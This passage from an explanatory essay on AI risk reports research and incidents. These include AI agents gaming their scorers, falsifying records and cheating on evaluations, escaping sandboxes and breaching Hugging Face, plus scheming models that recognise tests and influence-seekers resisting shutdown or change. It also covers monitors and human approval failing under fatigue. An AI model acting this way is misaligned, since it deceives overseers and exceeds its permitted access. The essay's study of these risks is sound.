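| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though El and Zou had explicitly told the models to stay truthful. Only the rate of disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

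The headline figures make the effect look larger and clearer than it is. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods, and the method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The largest figure, a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, does come from the same model and training method as the gain beside it, and it amounts to about three extra false posts in every hundred.

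The trade-off is also not always worthwhile. Training without text feedback raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation from 0.9% to 1.4% but improved its win rate against the original model by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A shop that noticed this would have little reason to keep the trained model.

I think the experiments are decent evidence that optimising for an audience's approval makes models somewhat less honest. They are weaker evidence about markets, because the simulated buyers never receive the product. A real customer can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone and leave a bad review. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act also bans deceptive selling. El and Zou left out these corrections, so their results don't show whether they would keep up with the deception.

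El and Zou do show why developers are the wrong people to ask for a fix. Meta or Alibaba can release a truthful model, but a seller can then train it on whatever customers respond to, and a seller who refuses may lose a few sales in every hundred to one who doesn't. El and Zou therefore recommend stronger governance and incentives that make the people who deploy these models pay for the harm they do.

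### Can people keep repairing their proxies?

Critics of Christiano's argument point out that institutions routinely correct bad proxies. YouTube's recommender at first maximised clicks, and YouTube later changed it to learn from human feedback. When factories polluted rivers, governments taxed and restricted the pollution without abolishing profit. On this view, the difficulty of banning social media doesn't matter much, because people can usually modify a bad system without banning it.

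Christiano accepts that such repairs will work for a while, so YouTube's change doesn't refute him. He worries about a later period when the economy is too complicated for people to work out what the repair should be. YouTube also had an easier job than most institutions would, because one company owned the recommender and could replace one proxy with a better one, whereas nobody can replace profit as a proxy in that way.

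Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that, in theory, a person who keeps updating the proxy can benefit from a machine that would ruin them if the proxy were fixed. As Neth explains, the person checks how much value changes when each attribute changes, then gives the machine a proxy containing only the most and least sensitive attributes while the others stay fixed. Repeating this leads to the best achievable state. But the person must be able to measure every attribute, and someone who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

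Neth also considers the cruder rule of stopping optimisation when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This does very well in the police example, where a chief who stops as soon as value falls ends up at about (6, 4), with a value of 4.45 out of a possible 4.47. If he notices late and stops at (8, 2), he still gets 4.24, which is much better than where he started. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) surveys several papers on similar ways of limiting optimisation.

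So people don't need to measure trust precisely, but they do need to know whether it is rising or falling. Neth warns that this can be hard, because harm may arrive late or have some other cause. It is harder still if the optimisation affects the evidence itself. Christiano's example is legislation optimised to appear to solve problems, which eventually creates that appearance by undermining people's ability to perceive them. In the police example, the equivalent would be a chief who could make trust appear to be rising.

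How likely this is depends partly on whether people can see what the machines are doing. Clarke notes that the officers who gamed CompStat were eventually found out, and thinks that machine learning systems may be harder to catch because they are harder to interpret. In a comment on his post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that such systems are much easier to interpret than human brains, so replacing individuals with them shouldn't make institutions more opaque, though he conceded that replacing a whole institution with a single system probably would. Another commenter, Ofer, thought that even replacing one person could be a problem, since it is easier to ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page than to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post.

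AI may also help with the repairs. One reader of *What failure looks like* expected Part I to be solved by default, because people could use AI to improve their own reasoning. Another argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align the next systems and to undo problems such as manipulation by click-maximising algorithms. Christiano's scenario assumes that AI is not well aligned, but in the same discussion he says his median expectation is that people will solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

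### What would make the failure permanent

A bad proxy that people could replace after a decade would do harm, but it would not be locked in. Clarke suggests five mechanisms that could prevent people from replacing a bad proxy.

Short-term incentives discourage any one firm or ministry from giving up a system that its rivals keep. Regulatory capture lets the people who profit from a system block attempts to restrict it; Clarke's example is the $17 million that Facebook spent on lobbying the US government in 2019. Genuine ambiguity makes it hard to agree that anything is wrong, because all the official numbers are improving and critics of the system have only a vague feeling to point to. Dependency makes it dangerous to switch the system off, especially once people have closed the medical and law schools that would train human replacements. The AI systems might also oppose being changed, since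 a change would lower their scores.

Clarke thinks that incentives, capture and ambiguity mainly cause delay, and that dependency and opposition could make the loss permanent. Shah agreed that dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in. He was less convinced by Clarke's example of biased predictive policing software, because it isn't obvious that a city should prefer more crime with only human bias to less crime with a biased algorithm.

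Critics reply that bad proxies could become a permanent catastrophe only if the AI resisted, and that this is the problem of power-seeking AI under another name. Without that resistance, the critics see no reason why lobbying or disagreement should be harder to overcome in a few hundred years than they are now. Dependency wouldn't necessarily prevent correction either, because people can depend on AI in general and still improve the particular systems they use. Christiano seems to accept part of this. In the discussion of his post, he says that if specifying goals were the only problem, developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people. He thinks AI killing everyone is a concern only because systems may learn to seek influence.

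Clarke's historical cases give the critics some support. The closest match for a permanent loss of control is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes gained from trading land for guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had good reason to trade. By 1872 the British had much of the power over the country's future. But the British had their own aims and fought to keep what they had taken, so they resemble a power-seeking AI more than a badly chosen statistic.

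The adoption of farming is a better case against the critics. Some archaeologists think farming made people less healthy for thousands of years, although others dispute this. Farming communities grew larger and displaced foragers, and after a few generations they had too many people and too few of the old skills to return to foraging. Competition and dependency were enough to bring this about without a hostile agent. This suggests that a bad arrangement can last a very long time without power-seeking AI, but it doesn't show that the result would be a catastrophe. Clarke himself lists possible outcomes ranging from gradual human extinction to a world that is better than today's but falls far short of what it could have been.

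For the less extreme outcomes, the most promising extra work is probably on measures that nobody has a reason to game. In the National Crime Victimization Survey, for example, the US government asks households about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police, so a police chief can't improve the results by failing to record crimes. A few researchers could design similar checks for an automated hospital or benefits office fairly cheaply. The checks would stay useful only as long as nobody tied pay, promotion or a model's training to them, and managers would be tempted to do that once the checks proved reliable.

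## AI systems that seek influence

A household crime survey would reveal a system that makes crimes harder to report, but not an influence-seeking system that really reduces crime because good results bring it more power.

Influence-seeking is different from pursuing a proxy. If a city replaced its count of reported burglaries with a perfect measure of safety, a system that had tried to lower the count would start making people safer. An influence-seeking system would do the same, but only as long as doing so helped it stay in charge.

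Scheming is a method rather than an aim. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines it as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. A company that openly tries to grow seeks influence without scheming, and an AI system could scheme for a reason other than power, such as to save a file its user wants to delete.

These categories can overlap. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, distinguishes systems that aim to do well in training, or aim at something close to that such as reward, from schemers, which want something that doing well would bring them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the former as "in many ways, notably safer". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also considers schemers the scariest kind of model, but he thinks a system that only wants reward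 will plausibly try to seize control of the reward process if that gets it more reward. Christiano doesn't think there is a clean line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that never pursued the proxy at all.

### How good performance selects for influence-seeking

Christiano argues in Part II of *What failure looks like* that training tries out an enormous number of ways of thinking and keeps the ones that perform well. Once some of these include a detailed understanding of the world, one that seeks influence will perform well too, because developers change or discard systems that perform badly. Good performance is therefore little evidence that a system does not seek influence.

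How often training would produce influence-seekers is an empirical question, and Christiano says he doesn't know the answer. They may be common among the systems that could score well, because many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while the developer's intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a system in small steps, so it might arrive at something that roughly does the right thing before any version is clever enough to gain by pretending. Christiano thinks this protection weakens later, because if a capable system still has a slightly wrong idea of its goal, making it a little more influence-seeking would improve its score as much as correcting the idea would. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers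 made a concerted effort to prevent it.

If a ministry adopts the obvious remedy of giving more authority to AI advisers that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way for an influence-seeking adviser to gain authority. A careless test of honesty could make matters worse by favouring the adviser that is best at imitating it.

People could also try to detect influence-seekers and remove them. This works only while the overseer understands more than the system being checked. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, other AI systems will have to do the policing, and training may have made some of them influence-seeking as well. Christiano's later talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes a world in which AI writes most code, runs most investment firms and does most of the monitoring of other AI. He doesn't think this is bad in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, AI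 systems acting together could eventually take over, but people don't let things get that far until they are confident that the systems wouldn't try.

The last step is a correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong together. Early on, influence-seekers mostly behave well, and the exceptions look like scandals. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a police system might defend itself when officials try to shut it down. Later, society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. An influence-seeker may then have more to gain from a strong position after a collapse than from continuing to behave well. Christiano expects the trigger to be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, and the disruption pushes others into conditions that their training didn't cover. Those fail too, while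 frightened people make mistakes. The failure could also happen without visible destruction, if automated forces ignored an order from military leaders.

It is hard to dispute that good performance can't distinguish an influence-seeker from an honest system, but the argument for correlated failure also assumes that many systems have the same disposition and act on it at around the same time. That is more likely if copies of a few models do most of the work than if thousands of unrelated programs do.

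### Does the story end in force?

Many readers took Part II to be about persuasion. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording led people to think his scenarios did not involve robot armies seizing control of the world. He cited a Vox article that had interpreted "influence" as influence over other people. Shulman argued that however the loss of control begins, it ends with AI controlling the means of coercive force, and that people need to know this to understand what they are trying to prevent.

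Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication. He said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he was reluctant to emphasise armies because he expected failure soon after it became possible, and there are easier ways to fail than for a united humanity to lose a war against machines. People who picture such a war may conclude that unity and stability would solve the problem, when in his view they would only delay it.

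Shulman's version suggests one way to make the problem easier. If AI systems ultimately take control by force, they will need to command weapons, police forces and power grids, and governments already decide who may command those. A government could refuse that authority to AI systems it can't verify. Christiano's reply is a reason not to rely on this too much, since an influence-seeker might take some other route. A government would also find it hard to hold back while rival armies automated.

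### Reasons to think this is the most tractable risk

Influence-seeking would arise in training, and only a handful of companies train the most capable systems. Proxy failures, by contrast, occur separately in every hospital, police force and company that picks a bad measure, and competitive delegation involves every firm with a competitor. If one AI developer found a fix for influence-seeking, it could build the fix into a model that millions of customers use. Developers also have a selfish reason to look for one, since a system that ignores its users will eventually ignore its developer too.

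Researchers can also experiment on AI systems in ways they can't experiment on institutions. They can put the same model through the same situation a thousand times, change one detail and run it again, and they can often read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Christiano said in his talk that if his worries about misaligned AI are justified, people will probably get clear experimental evidence before a catastrophe.

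The main argument against tractability is that success is hard to verify. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is an influence-seeker. An honest model always passes the developer's test, and an influence-seeker passes half the time. After ten independent passes, the chance that the model is an influence-seeker drops to about 0.01%. But if an influence-seeker recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well whenever it does, ten passes only reduce the chance from 10% to about 6%. If it recognises every test, the passes don't reduce the chance at all.

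Penalties have the same problem. They can teach a model either to behave or to hide its misbehavior, and Christiano says it is "very unclear" which. OpenAI says many faults in AI systems fade as the systems improve, but scheming gets more dangerous because better models should be better at it.

### Training a model not to scheme

OpenAI tried this in 2025 with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, by training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They could not measure a secret agenda directly, so they counted covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of information that mattered to the task. OpenAI acknowledges that this measure is itself a proxy.

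The training taught the models to read a short list of rules and reason about it before acting. The rules forbid covert action and strategic deception, require the model to report violations, and require it to refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. The researchers hoped that a model that reasons from principles would apply them in unfamiliar situations, where a model that had only learned which actions brought punishment might not. To test this, researchers who hadn't built the training situations used different methods to write more than 180 test situations, in 26 groups. OpenAI also tested the models on conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, in which a model might, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't.

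| Test | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 33-fold |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |
| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2-fold |

The last row uses a different measurement method, so its reduction isn't directly comparable to the others. But it is closest to what users see, and there the training removed only a little over half of the deception. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the reduction wasn't larger.

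Some of the thirtyfold improvement may come from models recognising tests and behaving accordingly. The models were more aware of being tested after the anti-scheming training, and also after ordinary training unrelated to scheming. Covert actions became more common when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. OpenAI expects more capable models to be even more aware of being tested if training methods don't change.

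This was quick progress for a field only a few years old. A small group sharply reduced a measured bad behaviour in situations the training hadn't covered, and nobody has a comparable result for regulatory capture or firms that cut their staff to match a competitor. The researchers still can't tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test. They could investigate that question only because the models wrote down their reasoning, and OpenAI urges developers not to train against that reasoning.

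### Handing the research to AI

Safety work may fall behind AI progress if each round of fixing and testing takes people months. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in automating this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking and power seeking.

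For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, saw its score on three to five benchmarks, and tried again. The researchers hid one more benchmark from the agents, and a monitoring system rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

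They measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before training}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before training}}$$

A model that gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 91% of the time afterwards would have closed 85% of the gap to 100%. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

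The researchers also gave 28 people with AI safety experience up to eight hours to propose methods. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts, so it probably benefited from some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

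The power-seeking result is the most relevant here and also one of the easiest to overinterpret. The experiment used a version of Llama with about 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Much of the test consisted of text-adventure games in which a player can gain power by harming others, and the hidden benchmark used other games from the same collection. A small model that grabs power in a game isn't hiding anything. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can remove open power-seeking, but it is little evidence about models that behave well until they can safely stop.

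Another part of the experiment comes closer to Christiano's worry that people will need AI to align AI more capable than themselves. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Both figures come from Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system invents awkward situations and judges how another behaves in them.

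Anthropic acknowledges that its agents can improve only what somebody can already measure, that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that Petri is only a proxy for behaviour in real use. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The checks on general ability covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and they could detect only large losses. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by as much as 12 percentage points, without triggering a rejection.

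The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they reran an existing method hoping for a lucky score, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour, and starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. So one more researcher proposing fixes for behaviour that already has a good benchmark probably won't add much. A researcher who built a reliable test for a failure that has none would give the agents something new to work on. Influence-seeking that AI systems hide during tests is the most important such failure and the hardest to write a test for.

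### Was Hugging Face a warning shot?

Christiano feared that there would be no serious response until a medium-sized failure served as a warning shot, and that catching small failures early might prevent that warning shot. Something close to the failure he had in mind occurred in July 2026.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models got out of their isolated test environments, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit software security flaws, with weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this activity.

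Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher studied how the agents had behaved. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

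The agents were mainly pursuing a proxy, their test scores. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check their methods, so the effort did not improve their scores.

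In pursuing the score, though, the agents behaved much as influence-seekers would. According to OpenAI, some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. One agent paused because the attack seemed to go beyond its task, then carried on after another agent posted permission to continue. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But these falsifications were aimed at the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same findings, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

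So the incident wasn't a case of patient scheming, but it is evidence for two other parts of Christiano's argument. First, selection for performance favoured a pattern that nobody wanted. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. Second, the agents' behaviour was highly correlated. Greenblatt attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the unreleased model was the main one involved, so most of the agents that pooled their work were probably copies of a single system.

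Smaller failures came first and didn't prompt a serious response. Agents started leaving one another messages in May, and late that month a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. They closed the gaps they knew about, accidentally cleared the message board, and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI led its staff to the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

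This supports Christiano's first fear. His second doesn't apply, because OpenAI was not good at catching small failures, which is largely why it had a bigger one.

The bigger incident did lead to fixes. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", delayed some training and moved staff to security and alignment work. It now requires its stronger models' written reasoning to be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It also found that the safeguards on its public products can make attacks of this kind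 over 100 times less likely. OpenAI worked out these figures itself after the event, and METR's investigation didn't cover the planned fixes.

The first repairs were not enough. In September another agent in training got out of a supposedly closed environment and reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then used AI agents to search the few remaining connections to its training systems for weaknesses, and that they found some in almost every one. OpenAI decided to train its most capable models without internet access only after this second failure. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, by the time training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of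 unauthorised activity by its agents, and METR and Redwood had found several further vulnerabilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI said it was monitoring all internal use of its models that involved tools.

Most of this is containment, which people can test by trying to break it. It is much harder to check whether the new training has changed what the models are disposed to do. The repairs are also the work of one company, OpenAI, which expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. That would weaken the argument that only a few developers need to act.

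METR wants outside researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents and whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address them. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI took three people a total of six days on site, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

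## Delegation under competition and the loss of human oversight

Managers in ordinary firms are also starting to leave work to AI agents, and they usually have less expertise and less time to think about it than the investigators at OpenAI.

The purchasing manager at the hammer factory used to choose the steel herself, by phoning suppliers and testing samples. Now an AI agent compares prices, picks a supplier and drafts each order. This is delegation, which isn't wrong in itself, since the owner had already delegated the same choices to the manager. The factory requires her to approve each order before it goes out, which is formal oversight. She has effective oversight only if she would notice an order for the wrong grade of steel and could stop it. The factory has lost control when nobody could take over the decisions from the agent even after noticing that they were bad, because the people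 who understood steel have left and the business couldn't survive the months it would take to replace them.

A manager who signs 200 orders a day, spending a few seconds on each, has formal oversight of them all but effective oversight of almost none. She may have more effective oversight if she lets the agent order without her approval and carefully examines ten random orders a day. If 5% of orders are bad and she recognises a bad one when she looks properly, she will find at least one on 40% of days, and in 92% of five-day weeks. But random checks are poor at finding rare faults, even disastrous ones. If only one order in 1,000 is bad, she will find one in fewer than 5% of weeks.

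### Why people stop checking

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises and knows about what is going on, so she is least able to step in when she is most needed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that "oversight degrades the overseer", applying Bainbridge's point to AI agents.

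The manager's attention weakens first. If the agent's first 300 orders were fine, reading the next one closely feels like a waste of time, and usually it is. She also sees the agent's choice of supplier before forming her own view, which makes her more likely to agree with it. And she is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, almost 30% of people in an experiment at Volvo Cars let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. In a simulated emergency, students followed robots away from the fire exits.

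Her skill fades more slowly. After two years of approving orders, she has forgotten which suppliers cut corners, and a new manager who has only ever approved orders may never learn. The Straits Times notes that airlines try to prevent this kind of skill loss by encouraging pilots to fly by hand now and then.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people in his research came to rely more on AI when it gave them direct answers than when it helped them deliberate. They were also worse at spotting even obvious mistakes when the AI later gave wrong answers. He adds that in workplaces with tight deadlines and productivity targets, it becomes sensible for employees to accept the output. A factory manager who questions an order loses ten minutes that day, while any benefit goes to the factory.

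A firm can keep requiring human approval after people have stopped checking the work, because the firm can then blame the approver if something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Careless approvals may also make later agents harder to check. Suppose a developer treats a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and trains the next version accordingly. If a tired user approves confident summaries that are easy to skim, the training produces more of them. This is another case of the proxy problem, with approval standing in for careful agreement. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not something they have observed.

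One objection is that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a long plan as the user tries to keep up. The difference is real, but it doesn't tell us how people will respond to it. Programmers have supervised agents long enough to offer some evidence.

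### How well do programmers supervise agents?

Many users supervise AI agents less as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. The experienced users may have learned when to trust it, or they may have got tired of being asked.

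Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better data for separating the two. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to do things such as run a command. That proves little by itself, since most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic hired a research vendor to give 1,053 paid testers a coding task, and in each session the vendor swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 13.6% of them stopped the command. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

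Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 89%. Anthropic's published counts are enough to work out how often the two checks overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

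The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so they were worse than usual at catching the commands it missed. This weakens the common argument that a person in the loop will catch what the machine misses.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so they deserve some suspicion. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a disaster would have had no consequences for them. In its article, Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But the drop over a session is roughly what we would expect from approval fatigue, and Anthropic, which sells the agent, had little reason to expect users to mind hearing that the old safeguard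 barely worked.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the sessions.

People still exercise some judgement. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although some presumably just want something different. Programmers have opinions about plans and don't have to review a hundred of them a day, which may be why they still scrutinize them.

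Many users had already bypassed the old safeguard themselves. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved shell commands in advance, and most of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The permission requests were tedious, which is enough to explain this behavior without competition.

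### When code arrives faster than reviewers can read it

Competition and targets matter more for a whole company's work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product.

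The company reached the target in the tenth month. By the end AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, going by the company's own labels, and the company had changed how it reviewed them:

| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
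| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that got a written comment rose from about 39 to about 65, so people didn't do less careful reviewing in total. But the number without one rose from about 61 to about 245, so roughly four times as much code went into the product without a person commenting on it. In both periods, about half of all pull requests were approved without comment.

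AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. So reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI more than they trusted their colleagues. They had too much to read, and human-written code also became less likely to get a human review.

It is unclear whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss security incidents and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. The company was an enthusiastic early adopter with no limit on its AI spending, so other firms may change more slowly.

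The study does show why a firm under pressure would want to cut human review. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to merging. Anthropic likewise says that business customers who use auto mode merge about 25% more pull requests, although this may be because the busiest programmers are the ones who choose it. Requiring human review of every change slows a firm down every day, and the firm may never see the benefits.

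A company that replaces poor human checks with better automated ones might become safer but less able to run without AI. The purchasing manager's factory would place fewer bad orders if a second AI system reviewed them, but it would have even less need for anyone who understands steel. The reviewer could also share the first agent's faults, especially if the same developer trained both.

### The six claims of *Gradual Disempowerment*

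In Kulveit and co-authors' *Gradual Disempowerment*, the same process runs through whole societies. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way through explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through implicit control, which comes from the fact that these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
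3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a loss of control in one can cause a loss in the others.
6. If they all drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently and perhaps without the means to survive.

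Implicit control is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. A government needs its citizens to pay taxes and staff its offices. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse. If AI did all of this work, a government could ignore its citizens without going bankrupt or being overthrown.

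In this argument, the risks in different systems reinforce each other. Suppose the hammer factory is the main employer in a town and replaces its workers with machines. The council now gets its revenue from the factory's profits and pays benefits to the former workers. The workers depend on the council and the council depends on the factory, but the factory no longer depends on either. Redistribution keeps people fed, but they now rely on the state to keep serving their interests even though it no longer needs them. Kulveit and co-authors also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

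Competition drives both the delegation of work to AI and the loss of human oversight. Kulveit and co-authors expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that don't, and governments to face similar pressure from rival states. Employers also have a reason to replace people with AI because they pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that have no equivalent for machines. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so AI takes those jobs sooner.

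People can lose influence without becoming poorer. In what Kulveit and co-authors call relative disempowerment, people keep a good income from investments or government payments but influence a shrinking share of decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The argument depends most on the third claim, and the evidence from programmers supports only part of it. That evidence shows that people can keep a formal right of approval while losing the ability to use it, but not that voters would lose power because their labour is no longer valuable. The closest precedent that Kulveit and co-authors offer is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. These states tend to be less accountable. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained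 one, and retired people in rich countries have plenty of political influence without working. These counterexamples have limits, because Norway still needs its workers and soldiers, and pensioners live among people who work. Strong institutions can probably survive if the state depends somewhat less on its citizens, but nobody has tested how much less.

### Accumulative risk

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises and criticises the account by Kulveit and his co-authors together with a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms build up until society can no longer absorb a shock. In her main scenario, manipulation, threats to digital security and biosecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations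 of rights slowly converge and set off an irreversible collapse.

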